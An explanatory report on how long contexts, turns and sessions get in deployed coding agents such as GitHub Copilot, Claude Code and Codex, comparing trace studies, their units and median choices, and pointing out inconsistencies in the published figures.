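# How long contexts and sessions get in deployed AI agents and robots

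## What is measured: calls, turns, sessions and tokens

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands, reading files, searching the web or sending messages, until the job is done or a person steps in. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the program keeps a record of the work so far and sends it to the model again for each decision. This input is called the model's context.

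Anyone who pays for, tests or supervises agents has reason to care how long contexts get in ordinary use. Most of the public evidence dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents, which write and test software. The published figures often seem to contradict each other, in large part because researchers use the same words for different things and average over different things when they report what is typical.

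### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks it to fix a failing test, for example, the program assembles a text from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the user's computer and, at the end, the user's message. It sends this text to the model, which processes it as tokens, often words or parts of words. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, appends the request and the output to the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. When the user writes again, the program adds the new message after everything that came before.

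A model call is one request to the model and its reply. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control. Bolin notes that a turn could contain hundreds of tool uses. A session is a series of turns that share one accumulated history.

The program sends the full history each time because, by default, the services do not carry history over from one call to the next, according to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. OpenAI offers an option to refer to an earlier response instead. As of January 2026, Codex did not use this option, partly to accommodate customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. The option would reduce network traffic, but the model would still have to process the full history as input.

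The total number of tokens the model reads grows much faster than the context. If the first call carries *b* tokens and each later call adds *d*, the *n*th call carries *b* + (*n* − 1)*d*, and all *n* calls together carry *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2. For example, if the context starts at 20K (20,000) tokens and grows by 2K per call, it reaches 38K by the 10th call, and the model has read 290K in total. By the 100th call, the context is 218K and the total is 11.9 million. Growth of 2K is about right for coding. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured average growth of 1,719 tokens per call in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1,838 in Codex, counting only calls where the context grew.

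That reading costs money, though less than the totals suggest. Providers keep a prefix cache, stored computation that lets a model reuse the unchanged beginning of a context. Without it, Claude Code would have to process its full history again on every turn, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for tokens read from the cache. Zhu and colleagues estimated that, even at that discount, re-read history made up 59.5% of the cost of about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers, while the text the models wrote made up 11.2%.

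The effect on reliability is less settled. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) links falling success to the number of steps rather than context length. But in *EdgeBench* (2026), a model with a 1-million-token context window scored roughly four to six points higher on long tasks than the same model with a 200K window. Losing history can also do harm. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), nearly all attempts to summarise the full history failed, and the agents repeated work they had already completed.

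Agents that take more actions are harder to supervise safely, since a person can approve five actions one by one but hardly five hundred. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the tool uses and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

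### One word, several units

Much of the evidence on agents in use comes from *TraceLab* and three other large studies. All four use traces, which are time-ordered records of an agent's model calls and tool uses, with or without their text. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of usage records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) did the same for four Microsoft 365 applications ("KV" is the stored computation behind the prefix cache). *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a general-purpose agent platform at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

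Two smaller studies, *CacheWise* (2026) and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), use "turn" to mean a single model call, which adds to the confusion. The table compares the terms.

| Source | One request to the model | User's message to handing back control | Turns with a shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | model call | turn | session |
| Liu and colleagues | LLM call; a "step" is an LLM call or a tool call | turn | session |
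| Zhu and colleagues | step, including the tool calls it produces | request | session |
| Zheng and colleagues | request | task (nearest equivalent) | session |
| Bolin | inference call | turn | thread |
| Anthropic | – | turn, measured as working time | session |
| *CacheWise* | turn | user request | session |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | turn | task | – |

A "request" is a whole turn in *TraceLab* but a single model call at Ant Group. The average *TraceLab* request contains 8.8 model calls, so confusing the two gives an error of about a factor of nine. Ant Group's "task" only roughly matches a turn. It covers work toward a goal and can include further exchanges with the user, and in more than a third of cases an automatic trigger rather than a person starts it.

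Nearly everyone uses the term "session", but it becomes ambiguous when an agent starts subagents, which are helper agents that usually have their own contexts. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) draws on 857 Claude Code sessions from one heavy user. Only 59 of them were conversations with that user, while 567 belonged to subagents and 154 were continuations after the program had shortened its history. The sessions contain 54,170 model calls in total. That is about 63 calls per session if every log counts as a session, but more than 900 if subagents and continuations are counted as part of the conversations they served. The average context per call is about 82K tokens under either definition. Some data can't be divided into sessions at all, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests to its public API belong together.

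A session's elapsed time runs from its first event to its last, and its active time is the part in which the model or a tool is working. The average session in *TraceLab* stayed open for 8.2 hours, with about 40 minutes of active time. Most of the rest was spent waiting for a human. In robotics, an "episode" is one recorded attempt by a robot at a task, but Zheng and colleagues use the word for a run of model calls that continue one history without a long pause.

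### Four quantities that pass for "context length"

Strictly, context length is the number of input tokens in a single call, including those read from the cache. For example, the first four calls in a session might have 20K, 40K, 60K and 80K input tokens. The agent then replaces older history with a summary so that the session can continue, which is called compaction, and the next two calls have 25K and 45K.

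The largest context in the session, its peak context, is 80K, and the mean over the six calls is 45K. The cumulative tokens, the sum over all six calls, are 270K, which counts the opening 20K at least four times. The context window is the largest context length that the model or product accepts, so it is a limit rather than a measurement. Sources define it differently. The window that Bolin describes, for example, has to hold the output as well as the input.

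The cumulative figure causes the most misreading because it can be many times larger than the context window even when nothing is wrong. In the Copilot data, the median call carries 68K tokens, while the median turn totals 227.6K because it adds together a few calls of moderate size. Reading that total as a context length would wrongly suggest that an ordinary Copilot turn overflows a 200K window. Arya and colleagues use the peak to estimate how much memory a session needs. To compare how much context different models carry, they sum over calls, so a context carried by ten calls counts ten times.

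Caching splits each of these counts in two. Suppose that in the six-call session the cache works perfectly until compaction, then starts over with the shortened history. Of the 270K tokens, 145K are re-read from the cache and 125K are new. Whether a log shows 270K under "input" depends on the provider. According to Zhu and colleagues, the input total in Codex logs includes cached tokens. In Claude Code logs, `input_tokens` excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, so the context length is the sum of three fields. An analyst who looked only at `input_tokens` could greatly underestimate the context length.

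Tokens logged as "new" are not always new material. If the user pauses long enough for the cached computation to expire, the next call processes the old history from scratch and the log records it as new input. In *TraceLab*, these cache misses added 3.8 times as many tokens as new text did. Context length should include cached tokens, because the context is equally long whether or not the cache has expired. The "new" and "cached" labels are billing categories, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) cautions that they do not show how the hardware processed the tokens.

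Compaction is hard to identify from a log. Zhu and colleagues infer it when the context drops by at least 64K tokens from near the session's peak and does not quickly recover. By that rule, the six-call session contains no compaction, because its context fell by only 55K. Arya and colleagues do not assign causes to the drops they see, because truncation or a switch to another model can produce the same pattern. Compaction also adds a model call, which reads the existing history and writes the summary that replaces it. If the log includes that call, at about 80K tokens, the cumulative total rises from 270K to about 350K.

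### What "typical" depends on

With four more short sessions, each with a single call of 10K tokens, the example has five sessions and ten calls in total. We can then ask how long a typical context is.

The five sessions peak at 10K, 10K, 10K, 10K and 80K tokens, so the median per session is 10K. The ten calls, from shortest to longest, are four of 10K, then 20K, 25K, 40K, 45K, 60K and 80K. The median per call is 22.5K, midway between the fifth and sixth values. Weighting each call by its tokens raises the median to 45K. The calls total 310K tokens, and the seven shortest hold 125K, so the eighth, at 45K, takes the running total past the halfway mark of 155K.

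All three medians are correct, although the largest is 4.5 times the smallest on the same data. The 10K median describes a randomly chosen user's session, the 22.5K median describes a randomly chosen request to a server, and the 45K median describes where most of the reading happens. "Typical context length" is ambiguous unless the median is specified.

Results outside the example also depend on what is counted. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, cached tokens per turn grew from 70K in the first tenth of a session to 372K in the last, a factor of 5.3, when all turns were pooled, which gave long sessions more weight. The factor was 3.8 when every session counted equally. Zheng and colleagues found that the median time between recurrences of automated jobs on their platform was 30 minutes when each group of jobs counted once, but 5.5 minutes when groups were weighted by their number of tasks. In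 the Copilot data, sessions with at least one compaction account for 7.8% of sessions but 44.2% of tokens.

Sometimes the weighting is unclear. Liu and colleagues put the median turn at 227.6K tokens and 4.5 model calls in a table, but at 160.2K tokens and 3 calls in their text, and do not reconcile the two. The table may average the turns within each session before taking a median over sessions, which would explain both the discrepancy and the fractional number of calls.

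High percentiles show how far the largest values lie from the middle, which the median alone does not. The 90th percentile (p90) is the value that 90% of values lie at or below, and the median is the 50th percentile. Anthropic reports that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds in the months up to February 2026, while the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeded, was over 45 minutes at the start of that year.

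In heavy-tailed distributions like this, a few very large values make up much of the total and pull the mean far above the median. The median session in *TraceLab* cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70 and the 99th percentile was $178. Copilot sessions lasted 4.2 minutes at the median and 62.6 minutes on average. This makes the median a poor guide to totals. At Ant Group the median session made two model calls. If all 948,400 sessions had made two, the trace would contain about 1.9 million calls. It contains 11.7 million, and the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of them.

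## GitHub Copilot: one week of production telemetry

Millions of developers have GitHub Copilot in their code editor, so it is a good source of data on ordinary use. In a paper posted in August 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, analysed a sample of records from its coding agent for the first week of June. The sample has 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 760.5 million model calls. The median per user was two sessions and 11 turns for the week, and the 90th percentile was eight sessions and 74 turns.

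### What the records cover

The records come from two editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. For each model or tool call, they include the time, duration, name of the model or tool, and whether the call succeeded. Model calls also have token counts. The records contain no prompts, source code, model replies or tool arguments. The token counts exclude reasoning tokens, which some models produce while working towards an answer, so the output figures understate how much the models wrote.

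The sample covers only regions in the United States and leaves out Copilot's cloud agent, which works on assigned tasks in GitHub's own computing environment. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined that agent through 7,581 publicly visible code contributions.

On 1 June, the first day of the week, GitHub started charging for Copilot by the token, including cached tokens, instead of by the request, which gave people a reason to keep contexts short. Three days later, GitHub (2026) announced context windows of one million tokens for VS Code, which let contexts grow. Liu and colleagues write that their results stayed consistent from January to June 2026, but they show figures only for this one week, so the size of either effect is unknown.

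### How long calls, turns and sessions get

The median call had a context length of 68K tokens. Most of that came from the cache, with a median of 63K cached tokens per call. The median output was 247 tokens, about 275 times shorter than the median context, and 88% of calls produced fewer than 1,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues do not give a 90th or 99th percentile for context length, the numbers a test designer would most want, but their compaction figures put a rough limit on how common long sessions were. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of all sessions and in 22.6% of those with prompts over 100K tokens. Even if every session with compaction was one of these long sessions, long sessions could make up at most 7.8 ÷ 22.6, or about 35%, of the total. If "long" means that at least one call went over 100K, then the peak context stayed below 100K in roughly two thirds of sessions or more.

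The paper has much more detail on sessions and turns:

| | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 3 | 7 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Model calls per session | 15 | 42.8 | 100.5 | 40.6 |
| Session duration (minutes) | 4.2 | 39.5 | 177.8 | 62.6 |
| Model calls per turn | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Cumulative input tokens per turn | 227.6K | 654.0K | 1.50M | 582.5K |
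| Turn duration (seconds) | 63.4 | 163.0 | 392.1 | 396.3 |

A small number of extremely long turns pull the average turn duration above the 90th percentile. Session durations include the user's pauses. In sessions with more than one turn, the median share of time was 80.1% for these pauses, 13.7% for model calls and 2.0% for tools. A session at the 90th percentile stays open for almost three hours, but the agent probably works for well under an hour of that.

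Sessions averaged 27–33 model calls at the weekend, compared with 22–28 on weekdays. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. The difference could also come from a change in the mix of users, because those who run the longest autonomous loops were relatively more active at the weekend.

The median for the main conversation may well be higher than the overall median of 68K, because subagents often start with short contexts and the study does not report their calls separately. In 63.3% of turns, at least some model calls overlapped in time, which Liu and colleagues attribute to independent subtasks and subagents. VS Code has a built-in subagent for exploring code, which GitHub (2026) described in its notes on the February release.

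### What fills the context

On average, conversation history makes up 48% of the input to a model call, and tool calls and their results make up 28%. The system prompt, which holds the product's standing instructions, is 14%. The remaining 10% is project-specific instructions and other supporting information. In a 68K-token context, that would be about 33K tokens of history, 19K of tool calls and results, 9.5K of system prompt and 7K of everything else.

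These shares probably change a lot with context length. A system prompt of 10K tokens is half of a 20K context but 5% of a 200K one, so history and tool output should make up a larger share of long contexts than of the average one. Liu and colleagues do not break the shares down by length. They also do not say whether tool output from earlier turns counts as history or as tool calls, so the boundary between the two largest categories is unclear.

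The fixed part of the context had shrunk shortly before the study. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that Copilot in VS Code now lets the model load full tool descriptions when it needs them, instead of sending all of them every time. GitHub (2026) lists this change among the releases of April and early May. A similar measurement from the start of the year might therefore have shown a larger fixed share, although Liu and colleagues report stability overall.

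Failed tool calls make contexts longer mainly because of what the agent does next. After a failed build, it reads the error, opens some files, changes the code and builds again, and each step adds to the history. For most tools, a failure returns about as much text as a success, or less. Software builds are the clearest exception. A successful build adds about 60 tokens at the median, and a failed one adds seven to eight times as many, which is still under 500.

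Liu and colleagues sorted turns into six groups by tool use, number of model calls, token consumption and other characteristics. One group, with 9.1% of turns, consists of long loops with failures. Its median turn has 36 model calls that each process more than 80K tokens, or about 2.9 million cumulative tokens. Liu and colleagues describe this as up to four times the normal amount of computation. That is consistent with the largest group, long loops of reading code, where the median is nine calls. But 36 calls is eight times the 4.5 in their table of typical turns.

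The failures don't explain all of the extra length. A turn with 34 rounds of tool use has many more chances for something to fail than a turn with three, and hard tasks produce both long turns and errors. The turns were also grouped partly by number of calls, so one group would be expected to contain very long turns. That group makes up 9.1% of turns, but the paper's summary treats this figure as the share of turns with a failed tool. The real share is probably higher, because the success rates of commands, builds and edits go as low as about 73%, and commands alone are 17% of all tool uses.

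### Compaction

*How VS Code Copilot Chat Compacts Your Conversation*, a developer's reading of the source code on alexop.dev, describes how compaction works in VS Code. When the context reaches about 80% of the window, the program starts preparing a summary in the background. It keeps the most recent exchanges word for word and has the model summarise the older ones under eight headings, including files touched, problems met and next steps. If the full record of the session is on disk, the summary also includes its location so that the agent can look up lost details. Later summaries build on earlier ones rather than on the original text.

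In the production data, the median compaction started when the context had reached 66% of the model's limit, but the triggers cluster near 50%, 65–66%, 80% and 100%. The source code explains some of these clusters. According to a blog post on alexop.dev, compaction usually starts at 80%, with an emergency threshold of 90% for when the cache is cold and a fallback for when the context no longer fits. Users can also start a compaction manually at any point. These rules do not explain the clusters at 50% and 66%. Liu and colleagues think that different models have different rules, but they see several clusters even for a single model. Visual Studio may also behave differently from VS Code, and the blog post may describe code newer than June.

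The median compaction removed 72.8% of the input tokens, and the middle half of compactions removed between 58% and 81%. At the median values, the context in a 200K window would grow to 132K tokens, drop to about 36K, and then have to grow by 96K before the next compaction. At about 1.8K per call, the rate Zhu and colleagues measured in other coding agents, this would take more than 50 calls, which is more than most Copilot sessions have in total. This fits the finding that most sessions with a compaction have only one, though the mean is 1.7 and the largest number observed is 40.

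Sessions that compact use 44.2% of all tokens, mostly because they make many model calls (37.1% of the total). Each of these sessions makes about seven times as many calls as other sessions, but each call carries only about a third more tokens. The difference per call is this small partly because compaction repeatedly shrinks the context during the session.

Compaction also took a median of 22% of the turn's total time. It makes much of the cache useless because it changes the beginning of the context. In about a third of cases, the share of input that came from the cache fell by 90% or more on the next call. Copilot's automatic mode therefore reconsiders which model to use after a compaction, when there is little cache left to lose by switching.

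### Five types of user

Liu and colleagues also divided the users into five types. The first four columns below come from their paper. The last is a rough estimate of context length, assuming one model call for each tool use and one more for the final answer.

| Type | Share of users | Tool uses per turn | Cumulative tokens per turn | Estimated tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, who mostly explore code | 41.7% | 4.8 | 203K | 35K |
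| Coders, who read, edit and run code | 30.4% | 6.2 | 417K | 58K |
| Terminal users, who mostly run commands | 11.0% | 4.0 | 213K | 43K |
| Deep-loop users, who delegate long tasks | 9.2% | 20.0 | 1.1M | 52K |
| Chat-only users, who never invoke tools | 7.6% | 0 | 23K | 23K |

The cumulative figures range from 23K to 1.1M, a factor of almost 50, but the estimated context lengths differ by a factor of only about 2.5. Deep-loop users have such large totals because their agents reread a context of fairly normal size about 20 times per turn. For chat-only users, the cumulative figure and the estimated context length are the same, because a turn without tools is normally a single call. The estimates are crude because they divide one median by another, but no reasonable correction would make the context lengths differ by a factor of 50.

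Liu and colleagues make this mistake when they discuss cache misses. They write that a single miss means reprocessing a median of 1.1M tokens for a deep-loop user, compared with 23K for a chat-only user. But a miss affects the context of one call, and the 1.1M is the total for a whole turn. Very few contexts in this data can have been that long, because even the one-million-token windows only reached VS Code in the middle of the week. On the estimates above, a miss for a deep-loop user means reprocessing about 50K tokens. Their advice to keep the cache longer for these users may still be right, but they greatly overstate the reason for it.

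A typical coder uses more tokens over a week than a typical deep-loop user because coders take more turns. The median is 50 turns in the week for coders and six for deep-loop users. Multiplying the medians gives about 21 million tokens for a typical coder and 6.6 million for a typical deep-loop user.

### Where the numbers disagree

The paper has several contradictions, some of which affect how long the contexts appear to be. The biggest is in the total number of tokens, which Liu and colleagues report as 95 trillion in the abstract but as 44.9 trillion input tokens and 39.3 billion output tokens in a table. The output is far too small to make up the difference. Over 760.5 million calls, the abstract's total gives an average of 125K tokens per call, and the table's gives 59K.

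The paper's other figures support the lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the daily averages per session give about 58K input tokens per call on weekdays and 72K at weekends. Dividing the average tokens per turn by the average number of calls gives 88K. None of these is close to 125K. The 95 trillion figure might count cached tokens twice, although that would give about 87 trillion, or it might come from a larger dataset. It could even be a copying error, since the same table lists 95.1 million turns. The figure is too unreliable to use for calculating an average context length.

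The difference between the median turn in the table (4.5 calls) and in the text (3 calls) is easier to explain. The table may average the turns within each session first, and there is some evidence for this. Every turn starts with exactly one call triggered by the user, and Liu and colleagues report that such calls make up 13% of the total. This implies nearly eight calls per turn, as do the overall totals. The table's average is 6.6, which would imply a user-triggered share of 15%. Averaging over sessions would explain the lower average if busy sessions also have longer turns. The chart of calls per turn counts sessions on its vertical axis, but the chart of tokens per turn counts turns, so the explanation is more convincing for calls than for tokens.

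Context length works out at about 51K tokens per call using the table's figures and 53K using the text's, so the choice between them hardly matters here. Both are lower than the 68K median across all calls, probably because long turns contribute more calls and have longer contexts.

The session figures are less reliable. The mean number of calls per session is 40.6 in the table, 56 if calculated from the totals, and between 22 and 33 in the daily averages. The compaction figures imply a mean of about 27, since 7.8% of sessions compact an average of 1.7 times and 0.5% of calls involve a compaction. The median is 15 in the table and 19 in a chart. Liu and colleagues say they used a subset of the data for everything except the aggregate figures, so different parts of the paper may rest on different samples. The median can safely be read as 15 to 20 calls, but the mean could be off by a factor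 of two.

The clearest error is in the output token counts. The totals give an average of 52 per call, which is impossible if the median is 247, because the calls at or above the median would alone bring the average to at least 123. This doesn't look like a misprint, since the chart of daily averages also works out at about 50 per call. The paper seems to use two incompatible ways of counting output. The discrepancy makes little difference to context length, which is nearly all input, but the ratio of 275 to 1 depends on the higher count being right.

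It is also unclear how long users pause between turns. A table gives a median of 2.9 minutes between the last model call of one turn and the first call of the next, but the text gives a median user idle time between turns of 25.2 minutes. The second figure comes from a chart that counts sessions, so it may be the total of all pauses in a session. A median total of 25.2 minutes would be hard to reconcile with a median session length of 4.2 minutes, since 94% of sessions have more than one turn.

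Outsiders could settle most of this with the underlying records. Liu and colleagues said they planned to release sanitised traces soon, but there was no sign of them by early December 2026. Even those traces could not show whether the agents did worse as their contexts grew, because the telemetry does not record whether tasks succeeded.

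## Released logs from Claude Code and Codex users

Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session on the user's own computer, so users can publish the kind of records that Microsoft has not yet released. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues published theirs as *TraceLab*, which covers 4,265 sessions and 357,161 model calls by 43 developers from September 2025 to June 2026. The developers used the agents for everyday research and programming at SyFI, a University of Washington lab that works on systems for running language models. Zhu and colleagues warn that the data reflect their own projects and habits, and researchers who study coding agents probably use them more heavily than most people.

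### From log files to token counts

A log lists the user's messages, the model's output, the tool uses and their results, each with a timestamp. It also contains the token counts the provider reported for each model call. The providers encrypt the model's reasoning, but the output token counts include it. An analyst can therefore discard the text and still know how long each context was.

Zhu and colleagues first run a program that converts both kinds of log into a table with one row per model call and reconciles how the two count cached tokens. A second program deletes the messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, keeping only their length in characters, and replaces the names of users, projects and sessions with consistent pseudonyms. An analyst can follow one person's sessions without learning who the person is, but can't check whether a 50K jump in context came from source code or test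 output.

Logs can also contain the same call more than once. *TokTier* (2026) used a similar method on ten months of Claude Code and Codex use by six people. Its software removed 26,578 duplicated or replayed records, 14.7% of the data from one of the two agents, and left 153,951 calls. Duplicates inflate cumulative token counts the most, because each one counts an entire context again.

### How the window limits what the data can show

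The table shows how many tokens each *TraceLab* call read from the cache.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60K | 126K | 467K | 918K | 194K |
| Codex | 67K | 116K | 202K | 231K | 117K |

The median call adds fewer than 900 new tokens to these for either agent, but the mean is 8.5K for Claude Code and 5.3K for Codex because some calls were made after the cache had expired. The mean context length is therefore about 203K for Claude Code and 122K for Codex.

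Percentiles can't be added up like this, because a call with an expired cache may have a very long context but almost no cached tokens. It is then counted at the bottom of the cached distribution when it should be in the middle or at the top. Among Claude Code calls with under 1K cached tokens, the median number of new tokens was 78K. Such calls are only about 2% of the total, so the true medians are probably only slightly higher than the cached ones.

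Claude Code and Codex calls had similar numbers of cached tokens up to the median, with Codex slightly higher at the 25th percentile. At the 99th percentile, Codex had only a quarter as many as Claude Code. Six of the 216,823 Codex calls had more than 256K cached tokens, compared with 24% of Claude Code calls.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code's longer context window. Codex has to compact sooner, so work that would have produced a 500K context in a larger window appears as several contexts under about 250K. The 99th percentile for Codex therefore mostly reflects the product's limit, and we can't tell from the data how much history the work would otherwise have accumulated. The same may be true of Claude Code, whose 99th percentile is not far below one million.

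By 24 July 2026, SyFI had expanded its release to 8,058 sessions from 52 users, and the mean context length had risen to 226K tokens for Claude Code and 125K for Codex. If the new release contains everything in the old one, the added calls averaged about 246K for Claude Code and 130K for Codex. Some of the change may come from the new users rather than from growth over time, but it is what one would expect if contexts had room to grow in Claude Code and not in Codex.

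Compaction rates point the same way. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. In full, their rule for recognising a compaction has three conditions:

- The context shrinks by at least 64K tokens from one call to the next.
- Before the drop, it was at least 75% of the longest context in the session.
- It does not get back to 75% of its earlier length within the next three calls.

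The last condition rules out cases where a single short call interrupts a long conversation. Of the 1,630 drops of at least 64K, 1,519 met all three conditions.

The rule misses some real compactions. If a compaction removes 73% of the context, the median in Copilot, the rule can detect it only when the context was longer than about 88K. The rule also misses a manual compaction at 150K if the same session later grows to 400K, because 150K is far below the session's peak. Manual compactions like this can be missed more easily in a large window, so the real rate for Claude Code may be somewhat higher than 4.5%.

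The comparison per session also exaggerates the difference, because Codex sessions averaged 136 calls and Claude Code sessions 52, which gave Codex sessions more chances to fill the window. Codex compacted once every 176 calls and Claude Code once every 494, so the rates per call differ by a factor of 2.8, while the share of sessions with a compaction differs by a factor of four.

This comparison is not controlled. Thirty-seven people used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, but only 16 used both, and people chose which agent to use for each task. The models, standing instructions and ways of dividing text into tokens also differ. Any of these differences could explain the small gap in medians, but they much less plausibly explain why Codex contexts almost never exceed 256K. Measuring the effect of the context window properly would require running the same agent on the same tasks with two different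 limits.

Contexts also shrink for reasons other than compaction. In Codex, 31% of calls that began with a user's message had a shorter context than the call before, compared with 1.7% in Claude Code. Most of the Codex reductions were well below the 64K threshold, and the logs do not show what caused them. The last call of a session therefore may not have the session's longest context.

### Sessions that stay open

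*TraceLab* sessions stayed open for 8.2 hours on average, almost a hundred times the median of 5.1 minutes. Waiting for people accounted for 92.3% of the total time.

The median session has only one user message, so it contains no waiting. But 1% of sessions stayed open for more than 206 hours, or over eight days, and these add at least two hours to the mean. Waits for a user's reply had a median of 1.4 minutes, a mean of 46.7 minutes and a 99th percentile of 13.9 hours.

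Zhu and colleagues therefore also report durations with each wait capped at one hour. They chose an hour because the cache has almost always expired by then, so a longer wait makes no difference to the next call. With the cap, the mean duration falls from 8.2 to 1.8 hours and the 99th percentile from 206 to 27 hours. People still account for 64.3% of the time.

The cap raises the median from 5.1 to 5.5 minutes, even though shortening the waits can't make a session longer. The capped figure is probably the sum of waiting, model and tool time, which can overlap, while the uncapped figure is the time from the first event to the last.

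Elapsed time is thus a poor guide to context length. The context doesn't grow when a developer leaves a session idle overnight. Active time can also be a poor guide, because slow tools take up so much of it. About 4% of tool calls lasted over a minute, but they took up 85% of tool time. A test suite that runs for half an hour might add only a few lines to the context.

### AgentX: traces recorded between the agent and the provider

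SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wanted realistic traffic for AgentX, its test of how well different chips and software can serve coding agents. Employees who volunteered sent their Claude Code or Codex traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the provider and records them. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that the firm collected about 8,300 sessions this way, with 3.4 million calls and 610 billion tokens. They released 393 of the Claude Code sessions, in which the median context length is 142K tokens.

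These sessions are not a random sample. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, each has at least 20 calls and no more than 10 subagents running at once, and comes from a recent version of Claude Code. The firm also removed duplicates, calls that only generate a session title, and calls that Claude Code makes to check whether an action is safe.

Quilici and colleagues call the 393 sessions representative of the full collection. However, the build command for SemiAnalysis' *cc-traces-weka-061526* (2026), an earlier release of 233 sessions, includes the setting `--sampling top`. This suggests that the firm ranked the sessions by some measure and took the highest, though it does not explain the setting on the page.

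The released files contain no text. SemiAnalysis divides the input of each call into blocks of 64 tokens and replaces each block with a hash, a code computed from the content. The same content always gives the same hash, but the hash does not reveal the content. The hashes are chained, so each one depends on its own block and everything before it.

For example, suppose a call has 640 tokens, which the dataset shows as blocks 0 to 9. If the next call repeats them and adds 128 tokens, it has blocks 0 to 11. A reader can tell that the first ten blocks are the same and that a cache could have supplied them. If the agent then compacts its history, the new context matches the old one only up to where the summary begins, and every block after that has a new code.

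Chaining also hides some repetition. If an agent reads the same file twice in a session, the second copy gets different codes because different text comes before it. The codes are also specific to each session, so nobody can use them to tell whether two employees worked on the same file. The logs show only the repetition that a prefix cache can use.

The block counts are only estimates of the token counts. SemiAnalysis can't tell from the proxy how Anthropic divides text into tokens, what Anthropic's servers add to the input, or what the encrypted reasoning contains, so the firm adds padding to make up the difference. The exact median in its *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* is 142,016 tokens, or 2,219 blocks of 64 tokens.

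The estimates are accurate on average but can be far too high for very long contexts. When SemiAnalysis compared them with the billed tokens, some were too high by as much as 260K. A few calls appeared to exceed one million tokens, although none actually did, so the firm dropped all calls above 990K. A remaining call listed at 900K may still have been much shorter, which makes the median more trustworthy than the top few percent.

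The proxy also could not originally tell parallel subagents apart, because Claude Code sent nothing to show which agent had made a call. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that Anthropic added identifiers after the firm raised the problem, but these still don't separate every context. NVIDIA's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* describes a June build in which 615 subagent records contained about 3,100 separate contexts, most of them for a single small job. In the 233-session release, subagents made 37% of all calls, so, as with Copilot, the median for the main conversations is probably higher than the overall median.

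AgentX and *TraceLab* used different methods but found similar context lengths for Claude Code. The *TraceLab* median is 126K cached tokens plus a little new input, about 10% below the AgentX median. Both medians are roughly twice the Copilot median of 68K. The data in both cases come from small groups of enthusiastic users, so the agreement does not show that a typical Claude Code user has contexts this long.

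### An earlier figure of 96K

SemiAnalysis has also given a much lower median of 96K tokens, based on 432,000 calls. The figure seems to come from posts on X, which PulseAugur's *Agentic AI workloads drive longer context, reshape inference economics* reproduces in shortened form. The excerpts contain no explanation of how the firm chose or counted the calls. According to one excerpt, about 50% of calls exceed 128K. If that were true of the same data, the median would be about 128K, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong or refers to something else. The 96K figure is too uncertain to rely on without the original analysis.

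The 20-call minimum is the most obvious of the AgentX filters that might have raised the median from 96K to 142K, but it could not have done so alone. The firm's full collection has 3.4 million calls across 8,300 sessions, an average of about 410 per session. Sessions below the minimum made at most 19 calls each, so even 8,300 of them would account for less than 5% of all calls. Removing 5% of calls, all from the bottom of the distribution, would move the median only to what was previously the 52nd or 53rd percentile.

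The removal of title and safety calls might matter more, because Claude Code may make many of them. If context lengths were distributed as in the Claude Code part of *TraceLab*, raising the median from 96K to 142K would have required the firm to remove more than a quarter of all calls, all of them short. The published material does not include the number of calls removed.

The effect looks smaller in the means. The full collection has a mean of about 179K tokens per call, and the filtered 233-session release has a mean of 207K, which is 15% higher. The medians differ by 48%. The comparison is rough because means and medians can move differently and the full collection includes Codex and more recent sessions. But it suggests that filtering explains only part of the gap between the medians. The rest could come from a different mix of agents or from contexts getting longer over time.

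Weighting alone can make a difference of this size. When Quilici and colleagues replayed the AgentX sessions on the model DeepSeek V4, the median call had 88K tokens instead of 142K. Each replay covers one hour, so it can include only some of the calls from a session with thousands, but may include all the calls from a short session. This probably gave shorter sessions more weight.

### Other released sessions

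Several other collections contain real users' sessions, often with the full text. The table compares them with the two above, using "session" and "turn" as defined at the start.

| Source | Size | Consent | Text | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 sessions | The lab's own use | No | Yes |
| Quilici and colleagues | 393 sessions | Employees opted in | No, hashed | Yes, estimated |
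| Richards and colleagues | 363,624 sessions, 635,886 turns | Public pages, no opt-in | Yes | Yes |
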